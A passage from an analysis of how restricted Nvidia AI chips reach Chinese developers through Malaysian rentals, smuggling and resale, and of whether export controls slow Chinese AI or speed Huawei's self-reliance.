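Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). An importer in China has little reason to hide AI servers, because selling them there is legal, but an exporter in Malaysia has more reason to. At $268,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips, around a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled chips. Part of the difference could have an innocent explanation. For instance, if a company sent Malaysian-made servers through Hong Kong, Malaysia might record Hong Kong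 as the destination.

### Which developers used the chips

The best evidence about users concerns large companies. Grunewald reports that Alibaba rented Nvidia servers from Megaspeed in Southeast Asia. Other reported rental deals involve ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, allegedly used restricted chips inside China. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had already prompted BIS to look into how Chinese developers legally rent Nvidia chips abroad.

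Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Even if the researchers are right, a developer may not have broken the law, because it could have used chips in a Malaysian data center.

The work the chips did is harder to establish, because most contracts and filings name the tenant and the servers but not what the servers were used for. The engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia were training a model, and ByteDance planned to use its Malaysian cluster for research and to serve customers. The delay over long distances does not rule out large-scale training from China, because the heavy exchange of data takes place inside the data center. ChinaTalk argues that it probably does, but a reader of its article pointed out that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably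 a bigger obstacle.

Chinese developers preferred foreign chips for training. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that they had built entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was public, and only two had used Chinese chips. But many of the others could have used legally purchased A100s or H800s, so this does not show how many relied on smuggled chips.

### Buyers with military ties

Chinese procurement records show that universities and research institutes still obtain restricted chips. C4ADS found that they bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026, for a total of $1.7 million. The buyers bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars and obtained them through companies without recognized credentials. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry.

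WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* lists Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of China's leading technical universities, among the institutions that have obtained restricted chips, and describes the university's defense ties as close. The title of Yang (2026), *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, indicates that some of the buyers were also on the US blacklist.

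The 56 chips in these records would fill seven servers, enough to adapt an existing model or run experiments but far too few to train a leading one. C4ADS covered only six months and counted only chips named in the documents, so the real number is almost certainly higher.

Like the cloud tenders that Reuters reviewed, these records rarely identify the research project, so a purchase by a university that works on missile guidance could be for medical imaging research. A record of a purchase inside China also may not show how the chip got there. It could have come through Malaysia, or entered legally before the controls and been resold since.

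These records are therefore good evidence that the controls fail to keep restricted chips away from institutions with military ties, but very weak evidence of how the Chinese military uses them. A secret weapons program would not publish its purchases, so the lack of evidence is not reassuring. The FBI alleges that Greg Lui sold a much larger supply of servers to the Chinese government, but how they were used is also unclear.

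### Did the routes keep Chinese AI near the frontier?

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's figures give slightly more than half. If either is right, third-country routes and smuggling roughly doubled what Chinese developers could use. The added chips were also among the best available, and their software was much better than Huawei's.

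China would have found it hard to replace the computing power it obtained through these routes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX operates in Tennessee. IFP calculated that without any exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026.

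Even with these routes, China has far less computing power than the United States. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* argued that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies. Chinese models have still stayed within months of American ones in quality, partly because of publicly available research and more efficient training methods. DeepSeek's V3, for example, needed only chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China.

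Both sides could be partly right. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model every eight months, a developer that lost half its chips would be about eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is a serious delay in AI, but the developer could still compete. The delay could grow, because developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

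Some of the remote capacity probably also went to work other than training leading models, such as ByteDance's video recommendations. Finding out how much each route contributed would require the leading Chinese developers' training records, which they have good reasons to keep secret.

### Would closing the routes speed up China's self-reliance?

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese companies that cannot rent or smuggle Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's instead, giving Huawei more money for research and customers who help it fix its software. Market shares provide some evidence for this. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI server chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022.

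But Nvidia's share would have fallen even if Chinese chipmakers had not improved, because the United States stopped it from selling its best products in China. The market share figures also do not show whether Huawei is making more chips than it would have without the controls.

Huawei probably lacks memory chips, not customers. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process about 60,000 advanced wafers per month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC made nothing else with this capacity. But the processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies can make only in small quantities. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. An order that ByteDance moved from Malaysia to Huawei would therefore mostly lengthen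 Huawei's waiting list.

Beijing has itself restricted American chips, including the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions in July 2025. IFP concludes that chip sales would add to China's domestic production rather than replace it. This conclusion is persuasive for the next few years, while Chinese factories can sell everything they make, but less so for the 2030s, when they may have to compete for customers.

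The critics have a stronger case on chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS, the memory maker YMTC began replacing American technology in 2019, with more than 800 employees from YMTC and its suppliers working on the effort full-time. YMTC faced no significant US controls at the time, but it acted because the United States had cut off the telecommunications company ZTE the year before. This suggests that fear of controls alone can push a company toward Chinese suppliers.

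CSIS also gives reasons to doubt that controls generally speed up Chinese progress. China had set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking tools in 2015. Its toolmakers' research spending was already growing very quickly before the controls, and that growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. China also came to dominate solar panels and the machines that make them without any American export controls.

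Controls can also take away foreign help. Before October 2022, American companies could generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. Equipment suppliers also trained staff at Chinese chip factories and sometimes helped develop the factories' manufacturing processes.

The effect of stopping South Korean sales would probably vary by machine. Chinese companies already make cleaning equipment and some etching and deposition tools for older chips, so they could win many of the orders that Korean companies lost. They are much further behind in equipment for stacking HBM. If Chinese memory companies could no longer buy Hanmi's bonders, a Chinese toolmaker would have a strong reason to develop its own, but the memory companies would have fewer good machines until those were ready.
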